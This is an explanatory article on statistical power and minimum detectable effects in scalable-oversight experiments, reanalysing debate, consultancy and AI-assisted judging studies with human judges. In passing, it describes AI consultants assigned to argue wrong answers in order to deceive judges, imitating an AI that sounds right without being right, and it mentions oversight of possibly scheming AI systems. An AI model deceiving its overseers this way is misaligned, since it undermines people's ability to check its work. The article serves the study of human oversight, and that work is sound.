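# Minimum Detectable Effects in Small Human Oversight Experiments

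## What is a minimum detectable effect in an experiment on human oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system has produced and decide whether to accept it. This becomes harder as AI systems take on work that the checker could not do, or could redo only with great effort. Researchers have proposed methods to help, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a person, and the study of these methods is called scalable oversight. Experiments can show whether a method helps only if they are large enough to distinguish a real improvement from luck. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true improvement that an experiment of a given size would probably find.

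### How an oversight experiment works

An oversight experiment needs a judge, who decides whether an answer or a piece of work is correct, and work that the judge cannot easily check alone. The experimenters must know the correct answer so that they can score the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges hard reading comprehension questions about science-fiction short stories they had not read. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Experts who had read the story argued before the judge and could reveal short verified quotations from it. Judges began 91% of the debates close to undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

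The outcome is judge accuracy, the share of judgments that match the known correct answer. The experimenters measure it in two or more conditions, which differ in the help the judge gets, and compare the results. This design doesn't require stories, so the judge could instead evaluate an episode, which is one complete run of an AI agent on a task, with its record of actions and its final result. The known answer would then be whether the agent did the task correctly.

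Debate is one of four set-ups that recur in this literature. Two experts argue for opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. The experts may be people or language models, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. The method rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions and then decides. The expert is assigned an answer at random and so argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case, to imitate an AI system that has learned from human approval to sound right without being right.

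In open consultancy, a single expert chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024) named the set-up in *Open consultancy* and argued that it can work even with an AI system that may be scheming against its users, as long as the system is trained to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

In assisted judging, the judge works with help from an AI, such as a chat, a critique that lists possible faults, or a guided view of the evidence. It can be hard to tell apart from open consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, in which people consulted a model through open-ended dialogue, as akin to open consultancy.

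### Why the comparison condition matters

The gain that a study reports is a difference between two accuracies, so it depends on the accuracy in the comparison condition, called the baseline accuracy, as much as on the accuracy of the method under test. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story questions, with language models as the experts. It reported that human judges were 88% accurate after a debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate therefore gained 10 percentage points over consultancy and 28 over the question and answers alone. It gained nothing over people who could read the story, for whom Khan and colleagues cite 89% accuracy and expect that figure to be a lower bound.

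Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who believes whatever the consultant claims is right half the time. In open consultancy, with an AI system that picks the correct answer in 90% of cases, the same judge is right 90% of the time, and a debate that produced 88% accuracy would look slightly worse. A gain over consultancy therefore shows that debate beats an unreliable adviser, but not that it would beat the ordinary practice of asking a mostly reliable system for its answer and reasons.

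### Sampling error, significance and power

Suppose two methods are equally useless, so judges guess in both conditions and have a 50% chance of being correct. With 50 judgments per condition, the measured accuracies will differ by 10 percentage points or more in over a third of such experiments, although the true difference is zero. This is sampling error, the gap between the result from a limited sample and the result an unlimited one would give. Its typical size is the standard error, which is 10 percentage points for the difference in this experiment.

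A significance test guards against mistaking such a gap for a real difference. At the usual two-sided 5% level, the test finds a significant difference in about 5% of experiments where no true difference exists, counting errors in both directions. To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is roughly 20 points, for example 35 correct judgments out of 50 against 25 out of 50.

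The test can also miss a difference that exists. Statistical power is the probability of a significant result when a true difference of a stated size is present. If assistance truly raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, the experiment with 50 judgments per condition would have a power of about 17%, so about five in six such studies would report no significant difference. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, proposed 80% as the general convention, because much lower power runs too great a risk of missing real effects and much higher power requires samples that are likely to exceed investigators' resources.

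The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design can detect with a stated power, here 80%, at a stated significance level, here 5% two-sided. J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, credits the definition to Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*. Howard Bloom, then at New York University, evaluated social programmes. His article gave a plain definition and an easy method of calculation, but the calculation was slightly older. He reports that the evaluators of a large job-training experiment had already used it to decide how many applicants to place in the control group.

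Bloom calculates the minimum detectable effect using two bell curves. One shows the differences an experiment would produce if the true difference were zero, and the other shows those it would produce if the true difference were the minimum detectable effect. For a two-sided test at 5%, the upper significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80% of the second curve to lie above that threshold, its centre must be another 0.84 standard errors higher. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* uses the same multiplier.

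Bloom preferred a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and lowers the multiplier to 2.49. He argued that evaluations inform decisions, and that a programme should be changed or dropped whether it has no effect or a harmful one. Oversight researchers have a reason to keep the two-sided test, because help can mislead a judge and they need to know when it does. For example, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive consultants made language model judges less accurate.

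### The formula for two conditions

For an outcome that is either right or wrong, the standard error depends on the accuracies themselves. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample-size calculation, gives the usual approximate formula for two independent groups of equal size:

n = [ z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The symbols are:

- n: the number of judgments in each condition
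- p₁: the true accuracy in the comparison condition (the baseline)
- p₂: the true accuracy with the method under test
- p̄: the average of p₁ and p₂
- z₁: 1.960, the value for a 5% two-sided significance level
- z₂: 0.842, the value for 80% power

The term p(1 − p) measures how much a right-or-wrong outcome varies. It is largest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when p is 90%. The formula assumes that judgments are independent, which is not true when several judges review the same episode or one judge reviews many episodes.

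Researchers can use the formula in both directions. If they can still choose the sample, they fix the difference that matters and solve for n. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises setting that difference, before any results arrive, at the smallest improvement that would change a decision. If the budget has already fixed n, they solve for the difference, and the answer is the minimum detectable effect:

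p₂ − p₁ = [ 1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ] / √n

### A worked example with 50 judgments per condition

In an example where n is 50, judges in the comparison condition can only guess between two answers, so p₁ is 0.50. The unknown p₂ appears on both sides of the equation, so the calculation starts from an estimate of p₂ and corrects it.

1. The shortcut supplies the guess. With both accuracies near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, and 2.8 times this is 0.28. So p₂ is about 0.78.
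2. With p₂ at 0.78 the average p̄ is 0.64. The first term is 1.960 × √0.4608 = 1.330, and the second is 0.842 × √0.4216 = 0.547.
3. Their sum is 1.877. Dividing by √50, which is 7.071, gives 0.265.
4. The corrected p₂ is then 0.765. A further round with this value gives 0.267, and more rounds leave that figure unchanged.

The minimum detectable effect is 26.7 percentage points. Judges would have to be right about 77% of the time with the new method, against 50% without it, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is slightly below the shortcut's estimate of 28 points because right-or-wrong outcomes vary less at 77% accuracy than at 50%. Tests that treat small counts more strictly, such as Fisher's exact test, raise the minimum by a point or two.

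The accuracies reported by Khan and colleagues show how much the required size of a study depends on the comparison condition. If those accuracies were exactly the true ones and all judgments were independent, a new experiment would need 38 judgments per condition to detect the rise from 60% with unaided judges to 88% with debate. It would need 221 per condition to detect the rise from 78% with consultancy to 88% with debate. A researcher with 50 judgments per condition would probably detect the first difference but miss the second.

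The formula assumes conditions of equal size, but a moderate imbalance raises the minimum detectable effect only slightly. Bloom calculated that a 60/40 split raises it by 2%, and a 70/30 split by 9%, compared with an even split of the same total. If the assisted condition is expensive to run, researchers can therefore make it the smaller one with little loss of sensitivity.

### Why half the threshold costs four times the judgments

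In the equation for the difference, n appears only under a square root, so halving the threshold takes four times as many judgments. By the shortcut, the threshold is 28 points with 50 judgments per condition, 14 with 200, and 7 with 800. This is because lucky and unlucky judgments partly cancel. With four times as many judgments, the total chance error only doubles, while the number it is divided by quadruples.

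The full formula gives a slightly larger sample size. With a 50% baseline, halving the threshold from 26.7 points to 13.4 takes about 215 judgments per condition, 4.3 times the original 50. The increase is more than fourfold because of the variation term again. Results vary more by chance at an accuracy of 63% than at 77%. If each judgment takes an expert three hours, the two conditions together take 300 hours at 50 judgments each and about 1,290 hours at 215.

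The same inverse-square relation between difference and sample size holds for other human evaluations of AI. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies comparisons in which people choose the better of two models' responses. If people prefer one model 56% of the time, a test needs about 731 judgments to have 90% power to detect the difference from an even split. Lee concludes that inconclusive human evaluations often result from too few judgments rather than from equally good models. Lee's sample sizes do not carry over to oversight experiments, because they are for comparing a single share with 50%, while an oversight experiment compares two shares with each other.

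### Percentage points and standardised effects

A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% is a gain of 10 percentage points, but it may also be described as "a 20% gain", since it is a 20% relative improvement and a 20% cut in the number of errors. Percentage points are the safer unit when the outcome is accuracy. Bloom kept the minimum detectable effect in the original units of the outcome for a similar reason, because such a figure is easier to interpret within one programme.

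Many fields nevertheless report standardised effects, because their outcomes are measured on scales that can't otherwise be compared. Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, the typical distance of individual results from their mean. Cohen labelled 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He gave the example of IQ scores, which have a standard deviation of 15, so a medium difference is 7.5 points. Hedges' g corrects d for small samples, in which d comes out slightly too large. The correction is about 4% with 10 judgments in each condition and less than 1% with 50.

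For right-or-wrong judgments, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which equals 0.5 at 50% accuracy. Near that baseline, Cohen's d is roughly the gain in accuracy, written as a decimal, divided by 0.5. A gain of 10 percentage points is a d of 0.2, and a gain of 25 points is a d of 0.5. By Cohen's convention, a method that raises judges' accuracy from 50% to 60% has a small effect, but people who rely on those judges might value it highly.

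For two proportions, Cohen used a related index, h, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that equal values of h are about equally hard to detect. In his table, detecting an h of 0.20 takes 392 cases per group. He lists 40% and 50% as one pair that far apart, and by symmetry 50% and 60% is another. The two-proportion formula gives 388 for the second pair, so the two methods agree closely. The 27-point difference in the worked example corresponds to an h of about 0.56. An experiment with 50 judgments per condition therefore cannot reliably detect even a medium effect (an h of 0.50), which takes 63 per condition in Cohen's table.

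The simple conversion fails at high accuracy. Cohen lists 80% against 87%, and 90% against 95%, as further pairs with an h of about 0.20. A standardised effect of 0.2 is a gain of 10 points for judges who start at 50% but only 5 points for judges who start at 90%, so applying the 50% rule to the second group overstates their gain by a factor of two.

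## What gains have debate experiments with human judges reported?

Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 compared debate with consultancy for human judges. Each found in its main comparison that judges were about 9 or 10 percentage points more accurate after debate. Two earlier experiments with shorter debates found no significant gain. The four studies collected between 76 and 448 judgments per condition, and only the largest could reliably detect a gain of the size it reported.

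Most debate experiments with human judges report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant at the 5% level.

### Short debates without a gain

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on questions from QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. According to Michael and colleagues, who later drew on the same questions, judges in both experiments could read the story for 90 seconds, and the debaters had at most one chance to rebut each other. Debate did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

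Michael and colleagues offered several explanations. A debater who will face at most one rebuttal has less reason to avoid false claims than one whose opponent can always reply again. The judges couldn't ask questions. They had also skimmed the story, and may have learned more from it than from the debaters' short arguments. If so, judges who saw no debate already knew much of what they could have learned from one, which left little room for a gain.

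### A gain of 10 points from 250 judgments

Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story from the judges and let each debate run for as long as the judge wanted. They recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to both debate and judge. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations. Consultants had twice that allowance, so judges could receive as much text per round as they did in a debate. Judges competed on a score that rewarded confidence in the correct answer and fell slightly with each extra round.

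Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and in 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference with a p-value of 0.04. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies.

The minimum detectable effect follows from the two-proportion formula, adapted to conditions of unequal size. With a baseline of 74%, the calculation settles at an accuracy of 88% after debate:

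- The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors of 4.9 points each, or 9.7 points.
- The margin for 80% power is 0.842 standard errors of 5.2 points each, or 4.4 points.
- The minimum detectable effect is their sum, about 14 points.

The two standard errors differ because the first assumes that both conditions share one accuracy and the second uses 74% and 88%. If debate truly raised accuracy by 10 points, from 74% to 84%, this design would have had a 49% chance of finding a significant difference. For an 80% chance, the team would have needed about 260 judgments in each condition, or 520 in total instead of 250.

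The result's statistical significance was also fragile. The published percentages correspond to 130 correct judgments out of 154 after debate and 71 out of 96 after consultancy. These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, but they match the paper's breakdown of mistakes, whose percentages fit 24 wrong judgments in debates and 25 in consultancies. The counts give a p-value of about 0.043. With one fewer correct debate judgment, accuracy would still round to 84%, but the p-value would be about 0.059. A stricter version of the test, which corrects for the coarseness of small counts, gives about 0.063 even with all 130.

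The 95% confidence interval, the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well, runs from almost exactly zero to about 21 points. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that debate beat consultancy, but little about whether the advantage was 2 points or 20.

### Judges, questions and timing

These calculations assume independent judgments, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that theirs were not strictly independent, because they drew several questions from each story and held more than one debate on some questions. They found little sign that particular stories or questions determined the outcome. In a regression that allowed judges to differ in skill, the difference between debate and consultancy remained significant (p = 0.0487).

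Judges' accuracy varied a great deal. The two best judges made no mistakes in their combined 36 human debates. Subtracting these from the counts above leaves the other judges with 94 correct out of 118, or 80%. When a few people have this much influence, the comparison depends on how many sessions each judge had in each condition.

The conditions also started at different times. Data collection began in February 2023, but the team added consultancy only in June and AI debaters in July, and some participants changed in between. By the time regular feedback sessions began, the judges were experienced with human debates but still learning to handle consultants. This may have favoured debate, and a larger sample collected the same way would not remove the problem.

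### No difference with GPT-4 as the expert

Michael and colleagues repeated both set-ups with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Consultancy's 2-point advantage was not statistically significant.

This comparison had little chance of showing a gain. From a baseline of 80%, the smallest rise these sample sizes can reliably detect is between 14 and 15 points, which would put accuracy above 94%. Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5%, because some questions had debatable answers. Even if debate had brought judges to that ceiling, the result would have been significant only about 65% of the time. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 10, so the data do not rule out the 10-point gain that human debaters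 produced.

When human experts replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues read this as a sign that debate improves with more skilled experts while consultancy gets worse, but neither change is statistically significant.

Their analysis of consultancy offers a plausible mechanism. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one. A judge who catches an adviser lying can infer that the other answer is right.

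In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) presented the human result as evidence for using debate on hard tasks once AI debaters become strong enough, but cautioned that it came from only one domain. He and his co-authors had advised future experimenters to keep debates in free text and have the judge decide based on the whole transcript. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) have since examined free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research.

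### The same gain with stronger AI debaters

Khan and colleagues also used language models as experts, but made them more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 candidate arguments and a model selected the most convincing one. They did the same for the consultants.

The team trained 30 hired annotators and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. Each received a test batch of 47 questions, and together they made 953 judgments. Including training and pilot rounds, the project collected 6,476 judgments and took annotators over a thousand hours.

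Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy in two versions each. Human judges either questioned the experts during the session (interactive) or read a finished transcript (static). In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. They were equally accurate in static and interactive debates.

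If the 953 judgments were split evenly over the four set-ups, each would have about 240, or about 190 if the total also includes the judges who saw only the question and the two answers. Samples of this size can detect a gain of 10 to 11 points over the 78% that the paper reports for consultancy. A true 10-point gain would have had a 74% to 83% chance of reaching significance in each version, much better than the roughly 50% chance in the earlier experiment, although the p-value for the interactive result was again just below 0.05.

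The actual power was probably lower, because the judgments were not independent. Each judge made about 45 judgments, and the human experiments used only 200 questions, so the test included an average of at least four or five judgments per question.

Khan and colleagues found a gain from debate, whereas Michael and colleagues had found none with GPT-4. Judges were about equally accurate with AI consultants in the two studies, at 78% and 80%, but after AI debates they were 88% accurate in Khan and colleagues' study and 78% accurate in the earlier one. Stronger debaters may explain the difference, but the studies also used different judges and selected their questions differently. Khan and colleagues still considered the debaters the weak point, because the most common cause of mistakes in debates was a poor argument for the correct answer.

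### Claims on which judges already had opinions

Judges of the story questions began with no view about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 factual claims about COVID-19, a subject chosen because people had strong opinions on it. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

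The researchers chose 68 judges from 650 candidates on the recruitment platform Prolific, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. In each session, a judge marked a claim as true or false, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. After quality checks, 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions remained, each lasting about 11 minutes.

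Judges were right in 70.1% of cases after debate and 60.0% after consultancy (p < 0.01). If all sessions were independent, a sample of this size could detect a gain of about 9 points. This is the only one of the four studies whose reported gain exceeded its detectable gain, but the margin is small, and independence is doubtful because each judge took part in several sessions.

The 10-point gap between the methods is larger than the improvement from debate. Judges in the debate condition started at 63.2% accuracy and improved by 6.9 points, while judges in the consultancy condition started at 61.4% and got 1.4 points worse. The remaining 1.8 points of the gap are the difference in starting accuracy.

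Rahman and colleagues report the results separately for judges with each kind of prior belief:

- Mainstream judges were right in 71.1% of 232 debates and 55.9% of 227 consultancies, a gap of 15.2 points with a p-value below 0.01.
- Sceptical judges were right in 69.0% of 216 debates and 64.3% of 221 consultancies, a gap of 4.7 points with a p-value of 0.2.

They conclude that debate helped most where judges held mainstream views, but the data support this only weakly. In the sceptical half of the sample, the minimum detectable effect was about 12 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −4 to +13.5, so a 10-point gain for sceptical judges is still possible. The test of whether the two groups differed is the difference between their gaps, which is 10.5 points with a standard error of 6.3. This gives a p-value of about 0.10.

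The size of the mainstream gap is also due more to consultancy than to debate. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points among mainstream judges, 7.0 among sceptical judges and 6.9 in the whole sample. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points but raised sceptical judges' accuracy by 5.

### Before and after in the 2026 experiment

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts on Prolific to judge claims about 10 scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three turns of up to 100 words. They had no hidden text to quote from, so their advantage over the judges was what they already knew.

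The study analysed 507 participants in five conditions. Each participant took part in only one session, which avoids the problem of repeated judgments by the same person. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, saw the debate or consultancy, and then chose again.

The main finding is that 41.3% of the 92 judges in the basic debate condition chose the correct statement before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards, a gain of 16.3 points. Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the people who changed their answer. The percentages correspond to 19 judges who moved from wrong to right and 4 who moved from right to wrong. The p-value was 0.028 after correction for the many tests in the study. The 80 judges in the consultancy condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

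A significant change in one condition but not the other does not by itself show that the conditions differ. After the sessions, judges were right 57.6% of the time with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a gap of 8.9 points. An uncorrected two-proportion test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.25. With 92 and 80 judges, the minimum detectable effect was about 21 points, and a true gap of 8.9 points would have reached significance only about one time in five. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 500 judges per condition, almost as many as this study had across all five conditions.

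The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, before anyone had seen an argument. Almost all of that gap came from participants who held a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Among them, 20.0% of the debate group and 37.5% of the consultancy group initially chose the correct statement. The low start makes the debate group's before-and-after gain look larger, because a group that is unusually wrong by chance tends to move back towards the average when it answers again.

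The gaps in accuracy can also understate debate's advantage. The consultancy group had a larger share of people with a true general belief (60%, against 51% in the debate group), which raised its final accuracy. Within each belief group, final accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher with debate.

An alternative is to compare how much each group changed, which allows for their unequal starting points. Debate judges improved by 16.3 points and consultancy judges declined by 2.5, a difference of 18.8 points. A simple calculation from the number of judges who switched gives a p-value of about 0.03, without correction for multiple tests. This comparison favours debate most, but it also depends most on the debate group's low starting point.

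Two other groups in the study help show how much this gain depended on chance. Both read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it, one with other people and the other with two language models. At that point, the 127 judges in the first group had improved by 11.0 points and the 105 in the second by 3.8. Including the original 92 judges, three groups had received the same treatment and gained about 16, 11 and 4 points.

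Pooled, these 324 judges went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points. They finished about 10 points ahead of the consultancy group, but with only 80 people in that group, the p-value is about 0.11. The difference in improvement between the two groups shrinks to 12.7 points, with a p-value of about 0.10. These pooled figures were calculated from the published results, and they suggest that 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than 16.

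### Voting, discussion and related questions

Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate about one aspect of a topic helped 89 judges answer a question about another aspect. The judges' accuracy was 58.4%, which did not differ significantly from guessing. The researchers interpret its similarity to the 57.6% in the basic condition as a sign that the benefit carried over. But the interval for the difference between the two accuracies runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, which includes a loss of the entire benefit.

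Group votes produced the largest final accuracies. The researchers sorted judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence. Both gains were significant after correction. However, the votes reuse data from judges in the other conditions, so they are not a separate replication. Discussion after the debate produced no measurable gain. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% for people who talked with each other, and from 54.3% to 57.1% for people who talked with language models.

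### What the power analysis assumed

Before collecting data, Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 participants would give 80% power to detect a "medium" interaction, meaning that the effect of the method depends on whether the judge starts with a true or a false general belief. With five conditions and two kinds of belief, they needed at least 20 people in each of 10 cells.

The calculation used Cohen's f, which divides the spread of the group averages by the spread of individual results. For two groups of equal size, f is half of Cohen's d, so the assumed f of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.5, or a difference of 25 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%.

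The assumption was equally demanding for the interaction. Judges with true beliefs should be more accurate than judges with false ones, and an f of 0.25 means that the size of this advantage varies between conditions with a standard deviation of about 25 points. After the session, the advantage was 24 points in consultancy, 26 in the basic debate and 23 in the debate with a related question, a range of only 3 points.

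The planned minimum sample would have been far too small to test whether debate beats consultancy. It allowed 40 judges per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points from a 50% baseline. The researchers recruited more judges, which lowered the threshold to about 21 points. The effect labeled "medium" in the calculation corresponds to a large gain in accuracy.

### Where the advantage over consultancy comes from

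In the two studies that recorded answers before and after the session, debate mainly kept correct judges from changing their minds. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 4 of the 38 judges who were right at the start abandoned the correct answer after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after consultancy. Debate was no better at correcting mistakes. It brought 19 of 54 initially wrong judges (35%) to the right answer, while consultancy brought 16 of 39 (41%).

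Rahman and colleagues also found that mainstream judges went from right to wrong less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%). This makes sense because nobody contradicts a consultant that argues for a false answer.

The counts that Rahman and colleagues published can be used to estimate debate's gain over a more reliable consultant. Calculations from these counts put judges' accuracy at about 84% when the consultant defended the correct answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would match the 70.1% they reached with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, it would be about 79%. Judges might trust a more reliable consultant more, which would change both figures.

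### Reported gains and detectable gains

The table compares the reported gains with the minimum detectable effect of each design. The minimum detectable effects are calculated from the published sample sizes and baselines, assuming independent judgments, so they are somewhat too low wherever judges or questions recur. The range for Khan and colleagues assumes that judgments were spread evenly over the set-ups. The before-and-after figure for Carro and colleagues assumes that a quarter of judges change their answer, as they did in that condition.

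| Study | Judgments per condition (debate / comparison) | Comparison condition and its accuracy | Reported gain (points) | Detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 154 / 96 | Consultancy, 74% | +10 | 14 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts | 87 / 76 | Consultancy, 80% | −2 | 14 |
| Khan and colleagues | about 190 to 240 each | Consultancy, 78% | +10 | 10 to 11 |
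| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 448 / 448 | Consultancy, 60% | +10 | 9 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 232 / 227 | Consultancy, 56% | +15 | 13 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | 216 / 221 | Consultancy, 64% | +5 | 12 |
| Carro and colleagues, after the session | 92 / 80 | Consultancy, 49% | +9 | 21 |
| Carro and colleagues, before and after | 92, the same judges twice | Own answers before the debate, 41% | +16 | about 15 |

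## What gains has AI assistance brought to human judges?

Experiments on assisted judging have found little evidence that the help improves accuracy. In two 2026 studies, people checking finished agent episodes were 4 and 7 percentage points more accurate with a new tool than without it. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the samples were large enough to reliably detect only gains of about 20 points or more. A much larger experiment with exam-style questions could have detected a gain of about 3 points but found none.

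In most of these studies, judges in the comparison condition already see the AI's answer. Their judgments are correct about three-quarters of the time, so assistance can raise their accuracy by less than it could for people who can only guess.

### Early studies of chats and critiques

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and others from QuALITY, the reading comprehension set that debate researchers also used. On both sets, people with the model did better than people alone and better than the model alone. The comparison with the model alone matters more for oversight, because a judge can match the model by believing it.

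OpenAI researchers tested written critiques instead of chats. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with the model reported fewer of these false bugs than the model did alone.

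The critique studies mainly counted the flaws people found, not how accurately they judged the work. A reviewer who finds more flaws in both good and bad work may be no better at deciding which work to accept.

Later work has cast doubt on Bowman's result. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed his data and proposed that people had answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person cannot spot the model's errors. Its advantage would shrink as models become able to answer every question their judges can.

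The evidence for the proposed strategy comes from conversation length. In about 400 MMLU conversations, people who ended up with the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, and people who ended up with the wrong one took 5.6 (p = 0.013). A replication found a wider gap, 3.6 turns against 5.8. However, people may also talk longer about questions they find hard, whatever strategy they use. The QuALITY conversations showed no such gap, so the explanation covers only one of the two question sets.

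### Chatting with a model that is right 75% of the time

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried to remove the benefit of prior knowledge. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose them so that an OpenAI language model, asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

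Participants answered alone, chatted with the model and then answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

Accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71% after the chat. This is a large gain, but people who accepted the model's answer every time would have reached 75%. The 4-point shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.007).

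The experiment could detect such a small difference because the choice of questions had fixed the model's accuracy at 75%, so the standard error came only from the 768 human judgments. That error was about 1.6 points, and multiplying it by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 4 points.

The comparison between the two groups was less sensitive, with 384 judgments on each side. People who had read the opposing arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, and the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. From a baseline of 69%, a sample of this size can reliably detect only gains of about 9 points or more. If the arguments truly added 4 points, such a comparison would reach significance less than a quarter of the time.

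Participants chose the correct answer in 72 (38%) of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. The researchers read these 72 conversations and found that the model had supported the correct answer in 20 of them. In another 40, participants had noticed contradictions in the model's responses or pieced the answer together from its replies to several questions.

In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that the opposing arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Because they had not planned this test and each group contributed only about 96 such judgments, the gain is not yet established and needs testing in a new experiment.

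### Twenty minutes of research per question

For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Every participant saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of research questions, written by the same model, to help them check its answer. The other half had only the answer and explanation, so the comparison condition is open consultancy.

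Judges with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for judges without it (p = 0.19). Before the experiment, Recchia and colleagues calculated that the sample would give 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 percentage points, or four more correct answers out of 48.

The finished experiment was more sensitive than planned because participants' scores varied little. The standard deviation was 6 points in the group with the list and 4 in the other, probably because most people agreed with the model on most questions. With about 53 people in each group, the standard error of the difference was about 1 point and the minimum detectable effect about 3. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 1. For these 48 questions and this kind of help, the experiment rules out a gain near the 10-point advantage of debate over consultancy found in debate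 experiments.

This precision came from 5,088 judgments, which take about 1,700 hours at 20 minutes each. The basic payment of $17.50 per question comes to about $89,000.

The quality of the help may explain the result. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Doing the research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Someone who checks several claims in a mistaken explanation will find that some are true, and may take this as support for the conclusion.

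Another 10 people did the research without seeing an AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores ranged widely, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer was useless, but there is no sign in their results that it helped.

The published paper states that its null results apply only to the simple methods and settings tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight more broadly.

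### What 106 experiments found about people working with AI

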